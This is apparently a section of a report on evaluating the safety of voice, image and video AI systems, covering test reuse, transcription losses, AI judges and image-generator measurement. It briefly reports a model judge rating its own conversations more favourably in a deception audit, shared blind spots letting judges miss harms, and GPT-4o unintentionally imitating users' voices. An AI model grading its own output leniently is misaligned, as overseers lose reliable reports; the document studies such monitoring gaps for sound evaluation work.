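Rauh and colleagues found that, of 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms available by the end of 2023, 23% measured bias through associations between occupation and binary gender, and six of those measured nothing else. Age, religion, nationality, disability and social class got much less attention. An image generator could therefore score well by showing a balance of men and women as surgeons, yet still add poverty to pictures of Ghanaian streets when nobody requested it.

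Tests can also change purpose gradually as teams save time by building on each other's work. Researchers introduced a test of sentiment bias in 2019, and OpenAI modified it for GPT-3. DeepMind repeated that analysis with more prompts for its model Gopher. Google later used the Gopher prompts for a different purpose, to study toxicity in several languages for PaLM 2.

### Questions to ask before reusing a test

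Weidinger and colleagues advise evaluators to find out where a test came from, how well its original purpose matches the new one, and what norms reusing it would spread. One of their examples is hate speech classifiers, which developers typically train on conversations between people, such as those on social media. The table applies their advice to a team that wants to use one of these classifiers on a voice assistant's replies.

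| Question | What the team might find |
|---|---|
| Where did the material come from? | People wrote it to each other, in text |
| What was the test for? | Finding posts that a platform should remove |
| How does the new setting differ? | An assistant may rarely insult anyone but may agree with a hateful user |
| Whose norms does the test carry? | Those of the platform and the people who labelled the posts |
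| What can the new system do that the old material couldn't? | Mock a user's accent |

A classifier that worked well on social media may miss both agreement and mockery. Rauh and colleagues warn that a poorly matched test can be worse than no test, because its score gives people a false sense of security.

They suggest using an old test as a starting point for a new one. An image evaluator might reuse the design of WinoBias, in which pairs of sentences differ in one detail, rather than its list of occupations. The evaluator could request pictures of "a surgeon at home" and "a surgeon who uses a wheelchair at home", then check whether the two sets differ in anything besides the wheelchair.

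### Reading text tests aloud

The simplest way to adapt a text test for a voice system is to convert its prompts into speech. OpenAI did this in 2024 for its speech-to-speech model GPT-4o, using a speech synthesiser called Voice Engine, according to the model's system card. OpenAI then scored only the words of the replies, except where the sound itself mattered, as in tests for voice cloning.

By this measure, 5% of GPT-4o's replies to the written prompts were unsafe, compared with 7% of its replies to the spoken ones. The model's training to refuse harmful requests had therefore mostly carried over from text to speech. If each version had 1,000 independent prompts, a difference of that size would fall just short of statistical significance.

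OpenAI listed three weaknesses of the method. The synthesiser can misread a prompt, especially one containing equations or code, and the evaluator may then attribute the error to the voice model. Synthetic speech may not resemble users' real audio, which can include background noise, several people talking at once and unusual intonation. A spoken reply can also contain sound effects or the wrong voice, which a transcript would not show.

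To address part of the second weakness, OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English voices from speakers in many countries and found no difference in its safety behaviour. OpenAI took the third weakness seriously because, in rare cases during testing, GPT-4o had unintentionally imitated the user's voice. The company built a separate classifier to compare the sound of each reply with the approved voice, and in internal tests the classifier caught every meaningful deviation.

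Reading prompts aloud can raise or lower a model's score. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared responses to the same prompts in text and in audio. Microsoft's Phi-4 tended to give more toxic responses to the spoken versions, while Alibaba's Qwen2 tended to give more toxic responses to the written ones. The differences were not large, but their direction varied by model, so an evaluator can't predict a speech score by adjusting the text score by a fixed amount.

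### What current voice-model cards report

Developers still read prompts aloud, and OpenAI now also uses recordings of real users. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) describes two sets of tests for the voice model GPT-Live-1. For one set, OpenAI wrote prompts based on its safety policies and converted them to speech. The other set comes from conversations that users agreed to share. The table compares GPT-Live-1's scores on four subjects with those of the model behind OpenAI's earlier voice mode, and a perfect score is 1.

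| Subject | Synthetic prompts, old model | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Real recordings, old model | Real recordings, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Mental health | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scores much better than the old model with synthetic prompts and slightly worse with real recordings, although OpenAI says the drop is not statistically significant. On mental health, a 27-point gain with synthetic prompts disappears with real recordings. OpenAI says this is because real users are more ambiguous, talk for longer and keep pushing the model towards unsafe replies. If so, much of the difference comes from what people say and would remain even if the synthetic voices were perfect.

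The comparison with the old model also favours GPT-Live-1, because OpenAI built the set of real recordings around cases that the old model had handled badly. Even a model that was no safer overall would tend to do better on those cases, just because it made different mistakes. This makes it more worrying that GPT-Live-1 did not improve on mental health or emotional reliance.

OpenAI calls both sets "voice-native" and says that it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and evaluates that response. It does not specify whether the model receives the recording or the transcript, or whether the scorer evaluates the reply as audio or text. If both work from text, the test uses realistic conversations but does not measure how the model handles sound.

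Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) reports a capability score of 90.8% on a spoken version of ComplexFuncBench, a text benchmark in which a model carries out the steps of a travel booking. For safety, the card lists the kinds of evaluation the company carried out but gives no scores. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* does include figures comparing the safety of that model's text with its predecessor's, so customers can learn more about the safety of Google's written replies than of its spoken ones.

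### How much harm a transcript catches

Transcription converts a system's output into a form that an existing test can handle. A speech recogniser turns audio into text, a captioning program describes a picture in a sentence, or the evaluator splits a video into still frames for an image test. For example, *Forgive or forget* (2026) checks audio for toxic speech by transcribing it with a small speech recogniser and then running the text through a classifier called Detoxify.

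Harm can escape this process at three points, so the share of harmful clips that it catches is

share caught = (1 − *q*) × *a* × *c*

where *q* is the share of harm that the words don't carry, *a* is the chance that the transcript keeps the key words, and *c* is the text classifier's recall, meaning the share of harmful transcripts that it recognises. If *q* is 0.3 and both *a* and *c* are 0.9, the process catches 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 57%, of the harmful clips. Even a perfect recogniser and a perfect classifier could not catch more than 70%.

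Suppose a voice system produces harmful speech equally often in two dialects, but the recogniser transcribes one less accurately, so *a* is 0.7 for that dialect and the share caught falls to 44%. The table shows what the evaluator would measure if 10% of the clips in each dialect were harmful.

| | Dialect with *a* = 0.9 | Dialect with *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful clips | 10% | 10% |
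| Share of harm caught | 57% | 44% |
| Measured rate with no false alarms | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| Measured rate with false alarms on 2% and 5% of harmless clips | 7.5% | 8.9% |

In the third row, the system wrongly appears safer in the second dialect. But a poor recogniser can also turn harmless words into offensive ones. The last row assumes that this happens more often in the second dialect, so the system appears more harmful there. An evaluator who sees a difference between dialects therefore can't tell its cause, or even its true direction, without listening to some of the clips.

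The formula also affects the upper bound on the true violation rate when a test finds no violations. With 1,000 independent clips, that bound is normally 0.3%. If the process catches only 57% of harmful clips, the bound rises to about 0.53%, and at 44% it is about 0.68%.

### Harm that is not in the words

The value of *q* depends on which harms the evaluator counts. A transcript captures nearly all the content of spoken instructions for making a weapon, but it often can't reveal a cloned voice, which can do harm whatever it says. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) list other risks that transcripts often miss, including screams, sexual sounds and a child's voice speaking sexual content. They object to tests that only convert written prompts into speech, because these add no risks specific to sound. Their safeguard checks both the transcript and the sound itself.

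*Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few figures comparable to *q*. The researchers assembled 32,561 English clips and labelled whether any harm came from the words, the voice or both. Of the 16,232 harmful clips, 6,728 (41%) were harmful only because of the voice. If *a* and *c* are both 0.9, a transcript-based test would catch about 47% of the harmful clips in such a collection.

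That 41% is not an estimate for everyday speech, because Ba and colleagues created 12,816 of the clips by having a language model write harmless sentences and a speech synthesiser read them in menacing, suggestive or otherwise unpleasant voices. They also counted sarcasm and a frightening tone as harms, so an evaluator with a narrower definition would get a lower *q* from the same recordings.

In *ToxicTone* (2025), Luo, Lin and colleagues used real recordings to compare analysing transcripts with analysing audio directly. They collected 52,062 short clips of Mandarin speech, and at least four people labelled each one. They then trained classifiers on different kinds of information from the clips. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, where 100 is perfect.

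| Information given to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 57.5 |
| Audio, from the same family of models | 54.0 |
| Audio, from a different model | 60.9 |
| Transcript and emotional tone | 62.5 |
| Transcript, audio from the different model and emotional tone | 64.2 |

Audio alone did better or worse than the transcript depending on the model that processed it. Adding information about emotional tone to the transcript gave a clearer improvement, mainly because the classifier then found 70% of the toxic clips instead of 59%. All the methods did about equally well when the harm was in specific words, such as an insult.

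The way Luo and colleagues chose their clips probably makes transcripts seem more useful for detecting toxic speech than they are. They began with about 770,000 clips and used a text classifier to keep those whose transcripts looked toxic. This would have removed most clips with polite words and a threatening voice before anyone listened to them.

An AI judge that accepts audio can still base its assessment mainly on the words, so using one instead of a transcript does not automatically solve the problem either.

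### Recognition errors and dialect

Researchers usually measure a speech recogniser's mistakes by its word error rate:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of words it replaces with others, *D* the number it leaves out, *I* the number it adds, and *N* the number of words the speaker actually said. If mistakes fell at random and a clip's harm depended on one word, a word error rate of 30% would put *a* at roughly 0.7, the value for the second dialect in the example.

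A 2020 study tested five commercial speech recognisers on more than 2,000 matched utterances and found that the error rate was roughly double for speakers of African American English. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) tested five newer models on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers of the dialect.

More than a third of the utterances come from interviews recorded in the 1960s, and Mojarad and Tang selected utterances where particular dialect features could occur. They also had no comparison group, so their results don't show how much better the models would do with other speakers.

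Their main result is that different features of speech cause mistakes in different places. When speakers simplified the consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounded like "tes", the models mostly got that word wrong, and the error rate for the whole utterance barely changed. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the overall error rate more. In a safety test, even a small rise in the error rate can be serious if the model gets the insult wrong. Larger or better-trained models made fewer mistakes overall, but the effect of each feature did not consistently shrink.

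Speech recognisers have similar problems with other accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of English speech. In each collection, it compared the error rate for a standard accent with the rate for the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese English. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight collections. Because the study used the worst accent in each collection, its results show how badly a recogniser can fail some speakers, and the gap for a typical accent would be smaller.

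They also found that a newer recogniser can be much worse than an older one for a particular accent, by as much as 65 points. An evaluator who updates the recogniser during a project could therefore see the safety score change for reasons unrelated to the system under test. Developers may not notice these drops, since only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations that Metzger and colleagues found in developers' reports considered a range of accents.

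Speech recognisers can make more errors on some non-standard dialects than on others. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites a study of four groups in the Pacific Northwest of the United States in which error rates were lowest for white speakers, followed by speakers of African American English, Yakama English and Chicano English. An evaluator who tests a recogniser on only one minority dialect could miss a larger problem with another.

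All these studies used recordings of people. Generated speech in a clear, standard accent may be much easier to transcribe, in which case *a* could be close to 1. Transcription errors matter most when the system can speak in many accents, or when the evaluator also transcribes what users say.

Speech recognisers can also add words that nobody said. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) lists hallucinations among the possible limitations of the company's transcription models. If an invented phrase is offensive, it is wrongly attributed to the voice system being tested.

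### Captions and still frames

A caption leaves out much more than a speech transcript does. A captioning program might describe a picture as "an elderly man sitting in his living room" without mentioning the filthy carpet, and an evaluator testing for squalor would then find none. In the formula's terms, most of the harm is in the part of the picture the caption omits.

Captioning programs also have their own biases. Rauh and colleagues mention one that tended to describe people on motorcycles as male. Suppose an image generator produces pictures of 100 motorcyclists, half of them women, and the captioning program labels ten of the women as men. The evaluator will count 40 women and 60 men and may conclude that the generator favours men, which could lead the developer to adjust a generator that was already balanced.

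With video, the evaluator must choose how often to take a frame. If the evaluator takes one every *s* seconds, the chance of catching an event that lasts *d* seconds and can begin at any moment is *d*/*s*, up to a maximum of 1. Sampling every two seconds catches a half-second event a quarter of the time. If 4% of a generator's videos contain such an event, the test will find it in about 1% of the videos.

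Longer events don't have this problem. At the same sampling rate, the evaluator will always catch a three-second fire but will miss three out of four half-second punches. The generator may then seem to produce fires more often than punches, even when both are equally common. Taking a frame every half-second would catch both, but the evaluator would have to check 60 frames in a 30-second clip instead of 15.

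A test that uses one random frame from a 30-second clip has only a 1 in 60 chance of including a half-second event. Even a frame that includes the event may not be enough to recognise it. A still image of a hand against a cheek could show a slap or a caress, and it lacks the soundtrack that would distinguish them.

### When transcription is good enough

Transcription works best when the harm is in the words and the speech recogniser is accurate for every group of speakers in the test. An evaluator can reasonably use it to test whether a voice assistant gives instructions for making explosives or repeats a false claim about an election. It is a poor choice for detecting impersonation, intimidation or sexual sounds.

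Transcripts are also more useful for finding violations than for ruling them out. If a transcript contains working instructions for a bomb, the evaluator can confirm the problem by listening to that clip. But the evaluator learns little about the voices from a thousand transcripts that contain nothing harmful. Transcription can therefore serve as an inexpensive first check, with people or sound classifiers examining some of the clips that pass.

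To find out how much a transcription test misses, the evaluator can have people listen to a random sample of clips. Suppose they find 60 harmful clips among 300. They then read accurate, hand-made transcripts of those 60 and judge that the words alone are harmful in 42. The other 18 are harmful because of the voice, so *q* is 0.3. The recogniser keeps the key words in 38 of the 42, and the classifier flags 34 of those. The test therefore catches 34 of the 60 harmful clips, or about 57%, and most of the 26 it misses are the 18 that depend on the voice. A better recogniser would recover at most four more clips, and the classifier might miss some of those.

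With only 60 harmful clips, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 44% to 68%. The evaluator needs a separate sample for each important dialect, because an average could hide the gap between 57% and 44%.

The check also needs repeating when the system changes. Suppose a developer releases a more expressive voice, and the share of harm that isn't in the words rises from 10% to 40%. If *a* and *c* stay at 0.9 and 10% of clips are harmful in both versions, the measured rate falls from 7.3% to 4.9%. The new version would look a third safer even though just as many of its clips are harmful, because more of the harm is now in the voice.

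## Using AI models to judge images, audio and video

An evaluator can give a system's picture, recording or video directly to a model judge that accepts that medium, instead of converting it to text first. The judge can then respond to details the text might leave out, such as a filthy carpet in a picture or a menacing tone in a polite sentence. How reliably this works depends on the judge and the medium.

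### How a model judge works

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many of 200 generated pictures of an older person's home show squalor. The evaluator first writes a rubric, a set of criteria such as "Answer yes if a room contains rubbish, mould or ingrained dirt. Worn furniture does not count." The judge model receives each picture with the rubric and returns a label, in this case yes or no. A program counts the labels, and the share of yes answers is the observed violation rate. A rubric can also ask for a score from 1 to 5 or a short explanation.

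People then label a sample of the same pictures without seeing the judge's answers. Comparing their labels with the judge's gives its sensitivity (the share of violations it flags) and its specificity (the share of acceptable pictures it passes). If the judge keeps flagging worn furniture, the evaluator can reword the rubric, but has to test the new wording on fresh pictures. Google Cloud's customer guide, *evaluate judge model*, also treats human ratings as the ground truth for checking a judge.

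Many evaluators use a general multimodal model as the judge because it will try to apply almost any rubric and can explain its answers. A dedicated safety classifier is trained on labelled examples of harm. It is often faster, but the definitions of harm in its training data may not match the evaluator's. *Multi2AV-Safety*, which tests generators that produce video with sound, introduces PerceptGuard, a classifier trained on 87,211 labelled requests. PerceptGuard calculates a risk score in a single pass and writes an explanation only on demand.

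Evaluators can put their own questions to Google's Gemini Decision 1, released in November 2026, but it can only answer yes or no, choose from a set of options, or give a rating on a scale (Deutscher, 2026, *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API*). It accepts any mixture of text, images, audio and video up to 256,000 tokens, the small units into which a model divides its input. At 10 cents per million tokens, judging 10,000 items of the maximum size would cost $256.

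Google's API gives a confidence score with each answer. In the product announcement, *Gemini Decisions API*, Choi and Yu (2026) call its decisions "calibrated", meaning that answers given with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. An evaluator could then send only the uncertain cases to people. But a model can be well calibrated on everyday questions and overconfident about squalor or threatening voices, so the evaluator still needs to check its answers against human labels for the harm being tested. Google reports that the model beat two rivals on seven of nine benchmarks, but those results don't replace that check.

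Models can generate test cases as well as score the results. For *Multi2AV-Safety*, GPT-5 rewrote harmful descriptions as harmless counterparts, and other models turned descriptions into pictures, speech and video. A Qwen model from Alibaba screened the finished requests, and three people reviewed all the AI-made material in two rounds. Using models makes a test with 11,024 requests feasible, but the test cases can reflect the limitations of the models that made them. LTX-2, one of the models used to make the videos, was also one of the generators tested, so some of its inputs were videos it had generated.

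### Omni-UBench: fifteen judges compared

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest comparison of judges across media. It tested seven general models and eight dedicated guardrails on 183,977 requests from 37 existing collections. Each judge had to label a request safe or unsafe and name one of ten kinds of risk.

The safety score covers harmful requests, both plain and disguised by attackers. Utility is the share of ordinary, harmless requests that the judge passes. Reliability covers two kinds of false alarm. In one test, a harmless picture, recording or video comes with wording typical of jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown. In the other, Wang and colleagues replaced the content with a blank picture, silence or filler text, which contains nothing harmful for the judge to flag.

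The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores, each out of 100:

balanced score = (safety × utility × reliability)^(1/3)

A judge that flagged everything would find every harmful request but score zero for utility, so its overall score would be zero. If the scores were simply averaged, it could still get 33. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Safety | Utility | Reliability | Balanced score |
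|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 85.3 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 87.6 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 67.1 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, with extra safety training | 87.2 | 95.0 | 76.2 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 80.3 | 34.5 | 12.2 | 32.3 |

MiMo and Gemini are general models, so a model can score well without special safety training. OmniGuard and the retrained Qwen3 have almost the same balanced score but suit different work. Qwen3 is better if people will check everything the judge flags, because it misses fewer violations. OmniGuard raises fewer false alarms, so it would introduce less error into a count of rare violations that nobody checks, where false alarms can outnumber real cases.

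Recall (another name for sensitivity) also varied with the combination of media in which Wang and colleagues presented harmful requests. The averages were as follows.

| Media in the request | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.86 |
| Image | 0.89 |
| Audio | 0.90 |
| Video | 0.42 |
| Text and video | 0.76 |
| Text, video and audio | 0.93 |

Two of the 13 judges that accept video inflate the average recall for video alone. They caught nearly everything, but they also flagged about half of the blank videos. The other 11 had an average recall of 0.31. Wang and colleagues conclude that video is the hardest medium to judge, yet recall was highest when text and audio accompanied the video. One explanation is that judges handle video well only when words convey the harm. The judges also did badly on a collection in which a harmless picture and harmless text are dangerous together, with an average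 recall of 0.39.

All of these are requests that users might send to a system, so the scores don't show how well a judge would assess the pictures or clips that a generator produces. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Where a collection had no usable labels, four language models supplied them, and for some pictures and recordings these models worked from captions and transcripts made by Qwen models. If a caption left out the harm, all four could label the picture "safe", and a judge that detected the harm would be scored as wrong. People corrected cases where the four models disagreed, but that would not catch a mistake they all made.

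### How often judges agree with people

AI judges do best when the output is text, even if the user's request contained other media. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, three people and five AI judges labelled 500 written replies to such requests. The majority vote of the people matched that of the judges on whether a reply was harmful in 89.6% of cases, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.78. Across all the labels, the judges agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other, after allowing for chance (kappa of 0.82 and 0.84).

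Researchers sometimes report weaker evidence of agreement, such as similar average scores, which can match even when individual scores don't. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of conversations that include images, compares average scores from the judge and from humans on a sample of 50 replies. For two kinds of unsafe conversation with GPT-4.1, the judge's averages for safety awareness were 2.77 and 3.01, and the human averages were 2.81 and 3.00.

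*Multi2AV-Safety* compares judges on older image and speech collections. The table gives F1 scores, where 100 is perfect, for one general model and two dedicated classifiers.

| Collection | Qwen3-Omni-30B (general) | GuardReasoner-Omni | PerceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench (images) | 23.3 | 81.8 | 84.7 |
| MuTox (speech) | 35.2 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests as audio) | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

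The two classifiers had an advantage on the images because they had trained on other examples from UnsafeBench and so had learned what its makers count as unsafe. They had also trained on examples from MuTox but still did badly on it. Every request in AdvBench is harmful, so a judge could score 100 by flagging them all, which makes the near-perfect scores there less impressive.

The results for generated video are worse. Three AI judges (Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite) and three human experts assessed 32,592 clips with sound for *Multi2AV-Safety*. The experts were unanimous on 96.3% of the clips and the judges on 62.3%. By majority vote, the experts found 75.6% of the clips harmful and the judges 49.0%, so the judges must have missed at least 35% of the clips that the experts considered harmful. They missed harm that arose from the combination of sound and picture,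 as well as harmful text and symbols in the frames.

The experts had a description of the scene that each attack aimed for, which makes harm easier to spot. They also had a strict rule that a clip counted only if it showed the intended harm. The researchers reported the experts' labels instead of the judges'.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If an evaluator knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true violation rate from the observed one. As with attack success rates, the observed rate consists of the violations that the judge catches plus its false alarms, which make up a share of 1 − specificity of the acceptable outputs. Solving for the true rate gives

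true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and flags 5% of the clips from one video generator and 2.5% of those from another. The corrected rates are 0.03/0.78, or 3.8%, and 0.005/0.78, or 0.6%. The first generator's corrected rate is six times the second's, although the judge flagged its clips only twice as often. The table shows why, using 10,000 clips from each generator.

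| | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| Clips flagged | 500 | 250 |
| False alarms among them | 192 | 199 |
| Violations among them | 308 | 51 |
| Violations missed | 77 | 13 |
| True violation rate | 3.8% | 0.6% |

About 200 outputs from each generator are false alarms, which hide most of the difference between the two generators. When violations are rare, even a small false alarm rate matters more than missing a fairly large share of the violations.

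The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of specificity. If the estimate of 0.98 comes from ten false alarms among 500 harmless clips, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. At 1.1%, the corrected rates are 4.9% and 1.8%, less than a threefold gap. At 3.6%, the second generator's corrected rate is negative. A true rate can't be negative, so all of that generator's flagged clips could be false alarms.

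### Why one correction may not fit every system

The formula also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every system. This assumption fails for the *Multi2AV-Safety* clips. For each generator, the table gives the share of clips that a majority of judges found harmful and the share that a majority of experts found harmful.

| Generator | Judges | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 54.7% | 91.7% |
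| daVinci-MagiHuman | 54.4% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 40.1% | 51.9% |

The judges found equal rates of harmful clips for LTX-2 and daVinci-MagiHuman, but the experts found a gap of 13 percentage points. Applying the same correction to both generators cannot recover this gap, because the formula gives equal observed rates the same corrected rate. The judges missed at least 40% of LTX-2's harmful clips and at least 23% of Seedance's. A generator whose violations are subtle or depend on the soundtrack will therefore look safer than one whose violations are obvious.

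A judge's errors can also change with the prompts. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a human check of 2,869 replies from multimodal models. On harmful prompts, the judges, by majority vote, missed 18.3% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. On benign prompts, people found 45 harmful replies among 1,435 (3.1%), but the judges flagged 352 (24.5%). Correcting the judges' rate with the error rates from the harmful prompts gives about 20%, more than six times the rate people found.

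The evaluator can avoid the assumption by having people check two random samples from each system, one of flagged clips and one of clips that passed. For the second generator in the earlier example, people could check all 250 flagged clips and find the 51 violations, which are 0.51% of the 10,000 clips. If they also find one violation in a sample of 500 clips that passed, they can estimate that 0.2% of the 9,750 clips that passed, or about 20, are violations. The estimated violation rate for all 10,000 clips is then about 0.7%.

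This estimate is also uncertain. One violation in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to 1.1%, which would bring the total to 1.6%. Most of the checking should therefore go into the clips that passed, even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

### Shared blind spots and changing judges

A model used as a judge may miss the harms that the system under test produces most freely. If neither model has learned that a regional caricature is hostile, the generator will draw it and the judge will approve it. The risk is greatest when both models come from the same company or learned from similar data. In the deception audit described earlier, Opus 4.7 rated its own conversations far more favourably than GPT-5.5 rated them. People would have to read the conversations to find out which model's ratings were more accurate.

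Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of violations independently, a majority vote misses about 10%, but if they all miss the same ones, it still misses 20%. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, the majority vote flagged 49.0% of the clips, the same share as Doubao alone. Using one judge for many tests can also make benchmarks for different harms rank systems similarly.

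A judge may also ignore the image and rely on the text. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) tested for this by using Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o as judges on 400 cases that people had labelled. Each judge assessed the cases with the image and with only the text, both with and without a reference answer written by people. If a judge agrees with the human labels just as often without the image, it is making little use of the image and will probably miss harm that appears only there.

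A judge's accuracy can change after it has been tested, because a company may update a model without changing its name. If 1% of a generator's clips are violations and an update lowers the judge's specificity from 0.98 to 0.95 while its sensitivity stays at 0.80, the observed violation rate rises from 2.8% to 5.8%. The generator then appears about twice as harmful, even though its true violation rate is still 1%.

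Announced changes also cause problems. Google Cloud's older guide names Gemini 1.5 Pro as the default judge, but the company has not offered that model to new projects since April 2025, so someone starting a project today can't repeat an older test with the same judge. Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* describes a newer service in which Gemini 2.5 Flash does the scoring. Evaluators can prepare for such changes by recording the judge's exact version and keeping a set of human-labelled items to rerun whenever the judge changes. A judge with downloadable weights avoids the problem, as long as somebody keeps a copy.

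### Human raters have faults too

Supporters of model judges reply that human labels are a poor standard because people disagree, get tired and work slowly. Kappa among the human raters was 0.93 for the experts in *Multi2AV-Safety* but only 0.75 in the study with benign prompts, and no judge can agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves. If the three experts each spent a minute on every one of the 32,592 clips, they would need about 1,630 hours in total. Each of them also watched almost 25,000 clips that the group found harmful.

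These are good reasons to use fewer human labels, but not to do without them. Careless mistakes by individual raters tend to cancel out when several people label the same clip, while a judge that can't recognise a hostile symbol will miss it every time. People can also share a prejudice or a gap in their knowledge, so it matters who the raters are. For written replies, the agreement figures are good enough for a judge to do most of the scoring. For video with sound, a judge that misses more than a third of the harm is useful for finding examples, but people should produce the final figure.

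Combining the two saves a lot of time. With three raters and a minute per rating, checking 250 flagged clips and 500 that passed takes 37.5 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. It does much less to protect the raters, because they still have to watch every flagged clip, and those clips contain 51 of the 64 violations.

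## Tests built for images and for images with text

Some image models generate pictures, and others, called vision-language models, take pictures as input and reply in words. A generator does harm through what its pictures show, such as a real person in an invented sexual scene. A vision-language model more often does harm by giving bad advice about a picture, such as telling someone who photographs a bottle of bleach that it is safe to drink. ChatGPT does both jobs, but each needs its own tests.

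### Sampling a generator's pictures

The same prompt can produce a different picture each time, so evaluators usually request several pictures per prompt. How many they need depends on what they are scoring.

For unsafe content such as gore, people or a classifier judge each picture separately, and the evaluator reports the violation rate. Pictures from one prompt aren't independent trials, because they tend to pass or fail together. If a test has *n* pictures, with *m* per prompt and a correlation of ρ between results from the same prompt, then

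effective number of pictures = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.3, a set of 1,000 pictures gives about as much information as 270 independent pictures if it comes from 100 prompts, and about as much as 770 if it comes from 500 prompts. The evaluator should therefore spend most of the budget on new prompts.

Testing an image generator for stereotyping requires many pictures from the same prompt, because stereotyping shows only across a set. If half the surgeons a generator draws are women, most sets of 20 pictures will contain 6 to 14 women, so an evaluator who counts seven can't tell whether the generator favours men. With 500 pictures, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

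To score likeness, meaning whether a picture is recognisable as a real person, the evaluator needs reference photographs of people who have consented. Raters can look at each generated picture and choose which of five volunteers it shows. They will be right 20% of the time by guessing, so the share of recognisable pictures is roughly

(share correct − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2)

If raters choose correctly 60% of the time, about half of the pictures are recognisable. People who edit their holiday photographs want to stay recognisable, so a recognisable picture isn't a violation in itself. The evaluator should request both harmless and compromising edits of the same faces, and count a recognisable result as a violation only when the edit is compromising.

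### Measured rates for ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for prompts the company designed to produce forbidden pictures. Each prompt led to a safe picture, a block or an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. The table shows some of the results for Sunburst, one of the system's two models.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
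|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other, including real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

The filters matter most for sexual prompts. The safeguards stopped 99% of the sexual prompts that did not produce a safe picture, compared with 78% of such prompts about wrongdoing.

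The old system's overall rate of unsafe pictures was 1.64%. None of the differences in the rate of unsafe pictures between the old and new systems is statistically significant. Some categories are small. For example, the extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, in which the old system let through one unsafe picture and the new one let through none. Even with no failures in 39 independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 7%.

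OpenAI warns that the rates don't measure how often such prompts arise in normal use. Its users make 4 billion images a week, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the company's November announcement of a successor. If people also made one request like those in the test for every 10,000 images, or 400,000 a week, about 4,400 unsafe images would get through each week at Sunburst's rate.

The September card doesn't report rates of stereotyping or how often the filters block harmless requests. It also gives no separate figure for compromising pictures of real people, which it groups with religious satire and jailbreak attempts. In an unusual test of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI had the models write their reasoning and final answer inside a picture, then graded the answer. Neither model reached the company's "High" threshold for biological or cyber risk.

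### DIVE: 637 people judge the same pictures

The labels in OpenAI's test come from an automated system that applies the company's policy, and people may judge the same picture differently. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (*Whose View of Safety?*, 2025) studied such differences with a dataset called DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation). They had 637 people rate 1,000 generated pictures, each shown with its prompt. The raters came from 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. Each person rated about 50 pictures on a five-point scale for how harmful they found each picture and how harmful they thought others would find it.

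The raters' agreement beyond chance was only 0.24. But the pictures came from a contest to find unsafe outputs, and Rastogi and colleagues favoured those that earlier raters had disagreed about. Raters would probably disagree much less about a random sample of generated pictures.

Differences between broad groups were small. When a woman and a man rated pictures for harm to themselves, the woman gave the higher score with probability 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The corresponding figure was 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest raters. Gender, ethnicity or age alone is therefore a poor predictor of how one person will rate a picture.

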